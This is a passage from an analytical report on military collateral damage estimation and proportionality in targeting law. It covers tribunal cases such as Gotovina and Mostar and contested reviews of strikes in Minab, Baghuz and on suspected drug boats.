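Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, had a more basic objection to cutoff values. He argued that nobody can know whether the estimates compared with the cutoff are accurate unless someone checks them against actual deaths. A 2018 study quoted in Defense Daily found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Its co-author Larry Lewis, of the research organisation CNA, had worked on a Joint Staff study that recommended such a check in 2010.

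The radii draw on weapons tests, combat observations and physical models. Several choices in the method push forecasts upwards. For example, the tables round radii up and assume maximum population densities. The 2018 study accepted that forecasts might be too high for some kinds of strike and too low for others.

The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it was generally not practical to measure how much a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many other things affect them. Lewis strongly disagreed. The spokesman's point seems fair, since researchers would need to know what would have happened without the tool. But the critics were asking whether the tool's forecasts are accurate, which is easier to find out because researchers need only the predicted and actual casualties for a large number of strikes.

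But the actual casualties are hard to establish. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon attributed 352 civilian deaths to 20,205 coalition strikes against Islamic State between August 2014 and March 2017, or about one death for every 57 strikes, with 42 reports still open. The New York Times later visited more than 100 casualty sites and concluded that the air war's toll was far higher than the official count, which had by then reached 1,417 deaths in Iraq and Syria. For Raqqa alone, the coalition reported 178 killed, while RAND put civilian casualties at up to 1,600, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*.

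These totals do not show what share of strikes caused casualties that nobody had forecast. Working that out would require the forecast for each strike and how the deaths were distributed across strikes, since one disaster can account for a large part of a total.

McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) report in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* that outside sources alerted the Pentagon to 58% of the civilian casualties it identified for 2015 to 2017. They take the figure from an official review of air and artillery strikes in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa. They explain that harm inside buildings is particularly hard to detect in air campaigns. If three people die under the rubble and nobody reports them, a forecast of zero casualties will look correct. Comparing forecasts with military records alone would therefore probably make the forecasts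 look more accurate than they are.

The rule for accepting a report could have the same effect. The Department of War (2026) counts a casualty only if it finds that the casualty more likely than not occurred. Suppose ten strikes each have a 40% chance of having killed one civilian. On average four people would have died, but the official count would be zero. McNerney and colleagues found that, in practice, officials applied a higher standard than the one they advertised.

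Poor records make any comparison even harder. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that keep their data on separate spreadsheets and an official who had to fly to another country to review a video. One officer knew data was missing but could not tell the researchers how much.

### Why forecasts fail

The evidence on why civilians die unexpectedly is better than the evidence on how often they do. On CNA's *Larry Lewis* page, Lewis says this happens mainly when civilians are near a valid target or when the force mistakes them for the target. The Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, though they give no percentage. *Mistakes in War* (2024) adds secondary explosions and civilians who enter the area after the weapon is released. RAND mainly blamed conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence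 for civilian harm in Raqqa, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

A collateral damage estimate depends first on correct identification of the target. If analysts believe that four people in a car on an empty road are fighters, the forecast of civilian casualties is zero, since nobody else is nearby. If the four are actually a family, the strike kills four civilians even though the calculation contains no error. The analyst who makes the estimate only confirms that someone else has identified the target. Better intelligence might have prevented these deaths, but better weapon data would not have. According to Airwars, the official inquiry into the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021 noted that the video feed had obscured civilians.

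A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 failed in a different way. American forces dropped a guided bomb on a building to kill two snipers who were threatening Iraqi troops. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners had not made even an informal estimate of collateral damage, because the threat was immediate and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside.

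A formal estimate might not have helped much. It would have left out the secondary explosion, and it would probably have missed many of the people sheltering there unless someone had replaced the standard population figure with the real one. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, wrote that the general who approved the strike did not know about them and would have refused if he had. Isler's later view therefore differed from the general's decision mainly on the facts. Adams, in an article on how power affects commanders' judgment, suggests that this is typical, since commanders struggle more often with uncertainty about whether civilians are present than with how to weigh the harm they expect.

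### Would two analysts agree?

The Joint Chiefs intend the method to be "simple and repeatable", and the training requirements should help analysts apply it more consistently. Analysts must pass two exams, make accurate estimates under a certified colleague's supervision, and recertify if they go a year without practice. Instructors from different schools review the training programmes every two years.

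The instruction reports no test in which several analysts independently estimated collateral damage for the same target, so it does not show how closely their estimates agree. Neither Lewis nor the Pentagon mentions such a test in their dispute over accuracy. No results appear to be public, though the armed forces may have run such tests and kept them secret.

Under these rules, a small difference in measurement could change the estimate substantially. In the example of the flats, the night forecast was six because the building reached only into the outer half of the hazard radius. If a second analyst's measurement differs by perhaps half a metre and puts one corner in the inner half, the casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1 and the forecast becomes 24. With a cutoff of ten, the first analyst would leave the decision with the local commander and the second would send it to a higher headquarters.

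Analysts may also choose whether to base the hazard area on the nearest building or the weakest one, or to assess each building separately. Using a weaker building can raise the forecast. They may also replace the table's population figure with recent observations. An analyst with two nights of video showing lights in only three flats might reasonably enter a much lower number than a colleague who has only the table. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to explain such assumptions to the commander.

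Software can do the arithmetic and draw the circles around a target, but Central Command told Defense Daily that its tools need input from trained analysts. Two analysts who enter different building types for the same target will get different estimates.

Researchers could test this cheaply by giving twenty analysts the same imagery, target and weapon and comparing their worksheets. They could then repeat the test with analysts free to choose the weapon, which would probably produce more variation. Close agreement would be good evidence that analysts apply the procedure consistently, but not that their forecasts are right. Garlasco recalls using old Iraqi census figures in 2003. If a district's population had doubled since the census, every analyst who used those figures would have made the same mistake.

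### The decision that remains

In Adams's account, the staff explain to the commander what the target is worth and show the estimate of how many civilians the strike is likely to kill. The lawyer repeats that the harm must not be excessive, which the commander already knows. The room then goes quiet while the commander decides, with no chart or equation to consult.

The fifth question in the collateral damage estimation method asks whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. An analyst can use the worksheet to answer only the second part, which is why the Joint Chiefs repeat only that part when they explain Level 5. There is also no matching worksheet for military advantage. An analyst can forecast six casualties from a strike at night and three by day, but cannot use the same procedure to work out how many soldiers will die if the enemy command post survives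 until morning.

Death ratios do not settle whether an attack was proportionate either. Adams recalls that even Human Rights Watch did not object to a 2006 Israeli attack that killed two Hezbollah fighters and four civilians. In December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman called the same ratio, two civilians for each fighter, "tremendously positive" for the war in Gaza as a whole. JURIST's commentary rejects judging the whole war by that ratio, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack and a ratio for an entire war can hide attacks that were plainly excessive.

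An accurate forecast would settle some arguments between advisers, but the academics in the experiment by Statman and colleagues would still have disagreed even if they had been told that bombing the headquarters would kill exactly 200 people. Under a cutoff value of 100, the case would have gone to a more senior officer, who would have had to weigh the same deaths against the military advantage without any further rule.

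## Court cases in which judges and experts divided

When a targeting case reaches an international court, several judges examine the same evidence and publish their reasons, and those who disagree usually publish theirs too. Commanders, by contrast, seldom have to explain in public how they weighed expected deaths against military advantage. No other source shows in such detail how trained assessors judge the same record. The assessors in the cases below were mostly judges and prosecutors. Retired military lawyers tried to influence one case, but no court asked serving military lawyers to decide anything.

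### The committee on NATO's bombing

Between March and June 1999, NATO aircraft released more than 23,000 bombs and missiles in a campaign against Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. About 500 civilians died. Academics, lawyers for Yugoslavia and a Russian parliamentary committee complained to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), according to CBS News (2000). The ICTY prosecutor asked a committee whether to open an investigation, and the committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* advised against it.

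The committee thought the hard part of proportionality was applying it. It considered a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. Commanders with different doctrines, combat experience or national histories would not always agree in close cases either. It chose the reasonable commander as its standard, and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

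It did not test these predictions. The later experiment by Statman and colleagues supports the prediction about commanders, since American and Israeli officers set very different limits. It gives less support to the predicted contrast between lawyers and commanders, because the academics' median limit for the headquarters was higher than the officers'. However, these academics were scholars who write about war, not necessarily human rights lawyers.

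The committee discussed five attacks in detail, and in four of them the main issue was what the attackers knew or should have noticed. At the Grdelica gorge, an airman guided a bomb towards a railway bridge and hit a passenger train that had just come into view. He then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee agreed that the bridge was a military objective and that the first bomb did not warrant investigation. Its members disagreed about whether the airman had been reckless in releasing the second, but agreed not to recommend an investigation. The committee did not record how many members took each view.

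Only the bombing of Serbian state television in Belgrade directly raised the question of how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The attack killed between 10 and 17 people, and broadcasts reportedly resumed within hours. The committee first had to decide whether the station was a military objective. It thought an attack on the military communications network was lawful, but that some experts might well question an attack justified by propaganda alone. Assuming the station was a lawful target, the committee found that the deaths did not appear "clearly disproportionate".

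Amnesty International, which singled out this attack, disagreed with the committee. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, suggested three reasons to IWPR, a news organisation that followed the tribunal: her office had more experienced experts, it might have had more information, and it needed evidence that would stand up beyond reasonable doubt. If the last reason explains the difference, Amnesty and the committee may not have disagreed about the attack itself, because Amnesty was asking whether it was unlawful and the committee was asking whether to prosecute.

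The committee also had limited information. It interviewed nobody involved in the bombing, generally assumed that NATO's public statements were honest, and received only a general reply when it asked NATO about specific incidents. It advised against investigating because either the law was too unclear or the evidence was unlikely to be sufficient, so its advice was not a finding that every attack was lawful.

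### How 200 metres became a finding of guilt

The tribunal's most disputed targeting case concerned Operation Storm, in which Croatia retook the Krajina region from Serb forces in August 1995. General Ante Gotovina commanded the operation in the south of the region. His artillery fired at least 900 shells and rockets at Knin in a day and a half, and Croatian forces also shelled Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac. All four towns contained military targets.

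In 2011 the three trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at those targets or at the towns as a whole. They judged this by where the shells had landed. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a target they considered lawful, they accepted that the gunners had aimed at that target. They treated any impact farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In Knin they found at least 50 impacts between 300 and 700 metres from the nearest identified target.

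The judges considered whether the gunners had been firing at moving police or military vehicles, but found too little evidence that they had. They concluded that the army had attacked the towns indiscriminately, and that at least 20,000 civilians had fled as a result. This conclusion was central to their finding that Croatian leaders had conspired to remove the Serb population by force. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, to 18.

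No witness had proposed 200 metres. The figures below come from the ICTY's *Judgement* (2012) on appeal.

| Witness | Weapon | Estimate of error |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal factors, plus 18 to 60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, Gotovina's artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | 70 to 75 m in distance and 15 m along the axis |
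| Leslie, UN chief of staff in Knin | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | Within 400 m acceptable for a first shot |

The Croatian guns were 25 to 27 kilometres from Knin, much farther than in Konings's example, and he had said that errors grow with distance. The margin his figures give also depends on how the errors combine. He named muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density as external factors. If each caused its largest error in the same direction, the total would be 55 + 4 × 60 = 295 metres. If the errors were independent, a statistician would take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 132 metres. The trial judges' cutoff of 200 metres lies between the two, but they did not say they had reached it this way.

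### Where the appeal judges split

All five appeal judges held that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre standard, according to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*. The trial judges had neither explained the number nor linked it to any evidence. They had also applied it to all four towns, although the firing distances differed by up to eight kilometres.

The appeal judges then split three to two over what followed. Theodor Meron, Patrick Robinson and Mehmet Güney held that without a reliable margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. They also held that some shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving vehicles. They found the remaining evidence too ambiguous to prove an unlawful attack, and acquitted both men.

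Carmel Agius agreed that the 200-metre margin of error was wrong but thought that the distances between impacts and targets still mattered. Even Leslie's estimate of 400 metres, the widest in evidence, could not explain a shell that landed near Knin's cemetery, about 700 metres from the nearest target. Agius accused the majority of extending the margin of error "ad infinitum". He also found their reasoning contradictory, because they took a hit on a moving police car as a sign that the gunners could strike vehicles, yet accepted that the same army might have missed fixed targets by hundreds of metres.

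The impacts outside Knin are harder for the majority to explain, because all five judges accepted that there was no evidence of moving targets in the other three towns. In Gračac, shells fell about 800 metres from the nearest identified target, twice the distance Leslie gave. But Leslie was describing an acceptable first shot, not the greatest possible error, and faulty ammunition or a gunner's mistake could cause a few stray shells. Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 of the located impacts were more than 400 metres from a target, and the prosecution did not rebut this at the hearing.

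The judges also disagreed about their own task. The majority said it would review the remaining evidence afresh. Agius and Fausto Pocar replied that it first had to state the correct standard. Pocar asked whether the majority preferred 400 metres, 100 or none, and whether a court could base a legal presumption on a weapon's margin of error at all. The majority gave no number and expressly took no position on when an army may fire weapons of a given accuracy into a town.

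Experts had also read the same written order differently. Gotovina's order of 2 August on artillery support for the attack included "putting the towns" under fire. Konings thought soldiers might take this as permission for random shelling. Rajčić, who had helped carry out the order, said it meant targets already selected within the towns. Geoffrey Corn, an American expert on the law of war who testified for the defence, thought it could be read in several ways. The trial judges rejected Rajčić's explanation largely because of where the shells had landed, so the order became ambiguous again once the 200-metre standard was rejected.

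The judges therefore disagreed mainly about a factual question, where the gunners had aimed, and about the law governing appeals. They did not dispute that the distinction rule forbids treating a whole town as a target. Proportionality came up only in the attacks on Milan Martić, the Serb leader in Krajina. The Croatian army reported firing 12 shells at his apartment, in a residential area, and fired more at another place where it thought he might be. The trial judges accepted that he was a lawful target but found the risk to civilians excessive.

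The majority gave this finding little weight because the trial judges had not assessed the military advantage concretely or made findings about casualties. Agius replied that the trial judges did not need casualty findings, and he was right, since the rule depends on expected harm. The criticism about military advantage is stronger, because nobody can call harm excessive without considering what the attack might gain. But the majority did not decide whether the finding was wrong. The trial judges had declined to decide whether the shelling of Knin as a whole was proportionate, so even this long case produced hardly any reasoning about how to weigh harm against advantage.

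### The military lawyers who intervened

Many retired military lawyers were dismayed by the trial judgement. In November 2011, Emory University's law school brought together specialists in military operations to discuss it, according to a participant's account on Lawfare. Twelve experts then asked the appeal judges to reject the findings on artillery. They included former senior lawyers from the American and British forces, and William Fenrick, who had advised the tribunal's prosecutors for ten years (tportal, 2012). Walter Huffman, a retired American major general who also signed, set out his objections in *Margin of Error*, where he noted that few judicial opinions apply the law of war to artillery tactics.

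The group called the findings "inconsistent with reality", according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. Its members feared that commanders would have to meet a standard of accuracy that artillery cannot achieve. According to Duck of Minerva's *More on Gotovina* (2012), some critics complained that the trial judges had in effect treated a 4% error rate as a war crime.

That percentage depends on which shells one counts. The trial judges had pointed out that they could locate only some of the 900 impacts in Knin, and that a considerable portion of the ones they located were in civilian areas. If they had located 200, for example, 50 distant ones would be a quarter of the known impacts. But witnesses were probably more likely to report a shell beside a hospital than one inside a barracks, so a percentage based only on known impacts may overstate the error rate.

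One critic of the judgement wrote on Lawfare that all the former military lawyers he consulted shared his concerns. This is weak evidence of a consensus, because he chose colleagues he respected and they knew he wanted their reactions to the artillery findings. According to SENSE, the prosecution also objected that Corn, one of the twelve, had been Gotovina's expert witness. The appeal judges refused to admit the group's brief, partly because appeals depend mainly on what the parties submit. In their later ruling, all five judges agreed with the group that the 200-metre standard was unsound, including the two who would have upheld the convictions.

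### The bridge at Mostar

A later ICTY case, against Jadranko Prlić and five other Bosnian Croat leaders, came closer to a disagreement about how to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. In November 1993, Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the sixteenth-century Old Bridge in Mostar with tank fire. Bosnian government troops used the bridge to reach the front, and Muslim civilians relied on it for food and medicine.

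In 2013 the trial judges accepted that the bridge was a military objective. The majority, with Judge Jean-Claude Antonetti dissenting, still held that the harm was disproportionate, because losing the bridge almost completely isolated the Muslims on one bank and had a very serious psychological effect on the city's Muslims. The majority treated the destruction as the war crime of wanton destruction not justified by military necessity.

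The appeal judges overturned this in 2017, by four votes to one. They reasoned that if the bridge was a military target, destroying it offered a definite military advantage, so an essential element of the crime was missing. Pocar dissented again. Agius, who had sided with him in the Gotovina case, joined the majority.

The trial judges had weighed isolation and psychological harm against military advantage. The appeal judges disagreed with them about what the crime required, not about how to weigh these factors. The acquittal for wanton destruction does not settle whether the destruction broke the proportionality rule. The experts in Quebec also hesitated to count harms such as isolation and fear, so some lawyers would have rejected the trial judges' comparison before considering how much those harms weighed.

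### The Kunduz air strike

German Colonel Georg Klein called in the 2009 strike on the stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz. He relied on an Afghan informant who reported that only insurgents were at the trucks. The American crew had offered to fly low over the site first, which might have scattered the crowd, but he declined.

In 2010 federal prosecutors cleared Klein because he had not known about the civilians, but they added that the attack would have been proportionate even if he had had to expect several dozen civilian deaths. They argued that lives and military advantage have no common measure, so only an obvious excess would violate the rule. Other lawyers might reject that weighing, but the prosecutors did not need it to close the case, and no court had to decide whether it was right.

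Relatives of the dead sued Germany for compensation and lost at every level. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that German law on state liability did not cover combat operations abroad, and that Klein had not breached his duties in any case. Abdul Hanan, whose two young sons had died, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated properly. In 2021 the court unanimously rejected his complaint, though three of its 17 judges thought it had no jurisdiction.

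The families and the German authorities mainly disputed facts, namely what Klein knew and what he could have found out in the time he had. The European judges disagreed about the reach of human rights law. They ruled only on the investigation into the strike, so their unanimous verdict is not evidence that all 17 considered the bombing proportionate.

### What reaches a courtroom

Reversals and dissents make disagreement look more common than it is, because the attacks that reach trial are not representative of attacks in general. Suppose military lawyers reviewed 1,000 strikes and seriously disagreed about 30. If prosecutors took ten of those 30 to court and the judges split in five, anyone who studied only the trials would find disagreement in half the cases, even though the lawyers seriously disagreed about only 3% of the strikes. Prosecutors also try clear crimes, such as deliberate sniping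 at civilians, but those trials provide little evidence about close targeting decisions.

Appeals narrow the sample further, because each side argues the points it hopes to win and judges write at length about what the parties dispute. Gotovina's lawyers announced seven grounds of appeal and pursued four. The published opinions therefore contain many more pages on shells that landed 300 metres from a target than on shells that hit one.

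Convictions for disproportionate attacks are rare, which hides disagreement among lawyers. Prosecutors who doubt that they can meet the Rome Statute's demanding test bring other charges or none. The NATO committee treated unclear law as a reason not to investigate. If other prosecutors do the same, courts will rarely settle the questions lawyers disagree about most.

The standard of proof can also hide disagreement among judges. If one judge puts the chance that an attack was unlawful at 70% and another puts it at 5%, both should acquit because neither is sure beyond reasonable doubt, and the verdict would be unanimous. Military inquiries and human rights groups, which do not have to prove a crime, might reach opposite conclusions about the same attack.

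## Strike reviews that reached different conclusions

Courts examine very few attacks, but armed forces, UN investigators and journalists review many more. When two reviews of the same strike reach opposite conclusions, the reviewers may disagree about the law or may have seen different evidence. The attacking force has its own video and target files, and the files are usually classified. Outside investigators can often find survivors, whom the attacking force often cannot interview.

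Most of the reviewers below are UN investigators, academics, officers and journalists. The exceptions are a retired military lawyer who wrote about a school strike in Iran, and serving military lawyers who reportedly objected to a strike in Syria and to American attacks on suspected drug boats.

### Minab and Lamerd

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The same day, an American missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people, according to YAC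 News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Orenstein explains in *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) that the Iranians separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. They put up a fence, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. A US Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly took the coordinates from that database without checking them against recent images.

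Accounts differ even on the number of missiles. Crust News reports two hits. Orenstein reports three, the second of which struck the prayer room where the principal had gathered the surviving children. The difference could matter legally, because anyone who saw the result of the first hit in time to stop the next missile had a new duty to reconsider. If the missiles were already in flight and nobody could redirect them, the legal judgment depends entirely on the planning.

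### The official findings

American explanations of the mistake have changed. An early military inquiry blamed outdated data and a common human error, and denied that technology was the cause, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were also blaming staffing cuts and too much reliance on artificial intelligence, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The two explanations may be compatible. Völkerrechtsblog points out that targeting software shapes what people see and decide, so it can contribute to a human error such as trusting an old label on a screen.

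The Pentagon had still not published its full report in mid-October. Crust News, again citing Bloomberg, reports that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its own findings on 17 September. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission's investigators had written to Washington three times and received no reply. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, meaning one not directed at a specific military objective. That standard of proof is much lower than the one a criminal court applies.

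The mission based this finding on what it considered a reckless failure to verify the target. It described the school as "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

The mission found the attack at Lamerd disproportionate because American forces had chosen a missile that spreads fragments over a wide area. Disproportionality is hard for an outside body to establish. Fragments in the walls of nearby houses can show how far the weapon's effects reached, and may support an argument that a different weapon would have done less harm, but that argument concerns the duty to take precautions. To decide whether the harm was excessive, investigators also need to know what the attackers hoped to gain, and the people who knew had not answered the mission's letters.

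### Whether an honest mistake breaks the law

Several lawyers have analysed the Minab strike. Most accept roughly the same account, in which American planners aimed at the building and believed it was military, but they disagree about which rule, if any, the attack broke.

Orenstein thinks the strike violated the distinction rule on its face, because a target must actually be a military objective, whatever the attacker believes. He notes that the United States applies the rule less strictly and accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. In *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), Gabor Rona, a law professor who once worked for the ICRC, doubts that the strike violated the rule, for reasons close to the US position. He does not think that an attacker who sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks has deliberately attacked civilians. More evidence about the school would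 not settle the disagreement, because the two men differ over whether the rule depends on what the building was or on what the attacker believed.

Rona also hesitates over the word "indiscriminate", which lawyers normally use when the attacker does not care what the weapon hits. These missiles apparently hit what the planners had chosen. The UN mission seems to have reasoned that planners do not direct an attack at a military objective if they recklessly fail to check what the building is. Other lawyers could reasonably treat the same failure as a breach of the duty to take precautions.

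None of these arguments involves weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Rona thinks proportionality is not at issue because the planners expected no civilian harm. Orenstein agrees that a planner who believed the building was an empty military facility could have found the risk acceptable, but asks whether that belief was based on adequate checks.

Rona and Orenstein agree that the checks were probably inadequate. Orenstein stresses that the building could not move, that unclassified satellite images showed its new use, and that the area was open to observation. He finds it hard to reconcile relying on decade-old data with the duty to verify targets. Rona adds that a visual inspection would have shown a playground and bright murals. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the outdated intelligence as evidence that American forces had not taken all feasible precautions.

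*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026) argues instead that a careful analyst might have made the same mistake. It appeared on Lawfire, the blog of Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who was one of that service's most senior lawyers. The building had reportedly been the base's headquarters. A wall around it could have been a blast wall, and Guard officers dropping off their children might have looked like staff arriving for work. The post also points out that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day, and that the Pentagon's manual requires forces to be diligent, not to do everything possible.

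The post correctly suspected that early reports of at least 165 dead schoolgirls were wrong. The prosecutor's final count includes 73 boys and 47 girls. The argument from the number of targets is weaker, because the United States chose when the war would begin, and analysts can check a fixed building on a target list weeks beforehand, unlike a truck that appears on a road. The unpublished report could show how much checking they did.

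The post and Human Rights Watch agree that if Iran was using the base for military purposes, running a school beside it put the children at unnecessary risk, a point that critics of the strike seldom emphasise. The post goes further and argues that Iran would bear legal responsibility for the deaths if it had used the school as a shield. But Iran's breach would not release the attacker from its own duty to check.

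### Whether the mistake was a crime

Lawyers who agree that the strike was unlawful may still disagree about whether it was a war crime. Orenstein thinks the known facts fall well short of the Rome Statute's requirement that an attacker intentionally target civilian objects. He considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to show that an identifiable person knew, or should have known, of a duty to verify the target and neglected it.

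Rona agrees that a failure to take precautions is not clearly a crime under international law. He helped draft the document that defines the elements of the Rome Statute's crimes, and recalls that states deliberately left this failure out because they thought the standards too vague. But he argues that it is a war crime under American law. The US War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings used for religion, art, science or charity, and he thinks the rule can reasonably include a school. Orenstein reads the same act as a law about intentional killing and injury that exempts collateral damage, but he does not discuss the 1907 rule.

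The UN mission's conclusion depends on treating recklessness as enough for criminal liability. But under Additional Protocol I, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker launches it "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive civilian harm, and planners who thought the building was military did not have that knowledge. The mission would therefore have to rely on a broader crime under customary law, and specialists disagree about how broad that crime is.

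| Reviewer | Why American forces hit the school | Rule broken | War crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission | Reckless failure to verify the target | Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Yes, on reasonable grounds |
| Rona | Good-faith mistake based on old intelligence | Precautions, almost certainly; distinction doubtful | Yes under US law; unclear under international law |
| Orenstein | Old database entry that nobody checked | Distinction and precautions | Not on the known facts; dereliction of duty possible |
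| Lawfire post | Not yet established; a reasonable mistake is possible | Possibly none | No evidence of intent |

People not inclined to defend the strike also criticized the mission. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects its reasoning on war crimes, although the writer has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum addressed the strike in two articles in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examines whether it violated the law of armed conflict, and the second article covers accountability.

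Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. The Minab strike largely supports his argument. Reporters learned of the preliminary finding after 11 days, but Central Command's commander did not publicly link the strike to an American missile until 19 May, and the UN mission took nearly seven months. The law caused only part of the delay, though. Without resolving any legal dispute, the Pentagon could have told the public whether anyone had looked at a recent photograph of the building.

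### Baghuz, Syria

On 18 March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, Syria, the last town that Islamic State held. The Pentagon published conclusions about the strike only after The New York Times exposed it in November 2021. According to the newspaper, a special operations unit had called in the strike while relying on a drone with a standard-definition camera. Staff at an air operations centre in Qatar were watching sharper video and saw women and children.

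An Air Force lawyer at the centre, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, thought the strike might have been a war crime. He ordered the units involved to preserve their video and pressed his superiors and military investigators to look into it. When he felt that nobody had done so properly, he wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He also alleged that officers had avoided the normal checks on strikes by describing attacks as self-defence, which allowed them to act much faster.

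Central Command said the strike was legitimate self-defence and was proportionate. It told the newspaper that the bombs had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It could not classify the other 60, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes carried weapons.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered Army General Michael Garrett to conduct a new review. According to the Pentagon's May 2022 summary, Garrett found that the strike had killed 52 fighters, including one child, and four civilians, for a total of 56 dead. He found no violation of the law of war. The ground commander had believed that no civilians were in the area, though he relied on information that was not fully accurate. Garrett criticised how several levels of command had reported and investigated the strike.

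| Account | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Status unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command, 2021 | 16 | 4 | 60 | 80 |
| Garrett review, 2022 | 52 | 4 | 0 | 56 |

The number of civilians stayed at four, but the rest of the count changed substantially. On Central Command's figures, between four and 64 of the dead could have been civilians. A reviewer who applied the Protocol's presumption of civilian status would have reported 64. The presumption governs decisions to attack, so reviewers don't have to apply it when counting the dead, but how they classify people whose status is unknown can easily matter more than any choice about proportionality.

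Korsak and Garrett did not necessarily disagree about the law, and a lawyer could think both were right. Korsak had seen reason to suspect a crime and wanted a proper investigation, while Garrett had to decide, three years later and with much more evidence, whether there had been a violation. They may also have considered the decision using different information, since Korsak's concern arose from what the sharper video showed, and Garrett had to judge the ground commander by what the commander knew.

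The public cannot check Garrett's conclusion because most of his report is classified. An outside lawyer who wanted to challenge that conclusion would need to know what the ground commander saw on his screen, what other people told him, and how urgent the threat was. The reasonable commander standard depends on these facts about the commander's knowledge, and they are secret.

### The boat strikes

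On 2 September 2025 the United States killed 11 people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs. Many similar strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific. The Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that their members were "unlawful combatants".

NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at US Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, had warned in August, before the strikes began, that they could amount to extrajudicial killings. According to the report, more senior officials overruled him, including lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions that bind the executive branch. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers with knowledge of the operations had raised such concerns. NBC relied on unnamed sources,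 so outsiders cannot tell how detailed the lawyer's objections were.

If the account is right, the government settled the disagreement by relying on the higher office's authority. An officer at Southern Command has to work within an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel even if he finds it unconvincing. Later approvals from his office would show that lawyers were following the opinion, not that they agreed with it. Retired colleagues could disagree publicly, and many did, but serving lawyers generally could not.

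The reported objection was also about whether an armed conflict existed, a more basic question than distinction. The law of armed conflict lets forces kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but it applies only in an armed conflict. Outside one, the rules for police apply, and officers may normally use lethal force only to protect life. Most outside specialists thought that selling drugs, however deadly, was not the organised armed violence that creates an armed conflict. On that view, every strike was unlawful, whether or not the crews worked for a cartel.

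A lawyer who accepts that there is an armed conflict must still apply the distinction rule, which requires showing that the men on a given boat are fighters or are directly participating in hostilities, and not simply paid to carry cocaine. Under the ICRC's guidance, a smuggler would probably remain a civilian, because carrying drugs to market does no direct military harm. He might be a lawful target under the broader American test if the cartel is a hostile armed group and he belongs to it. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials did not believe they had to identify the people on board before striking.

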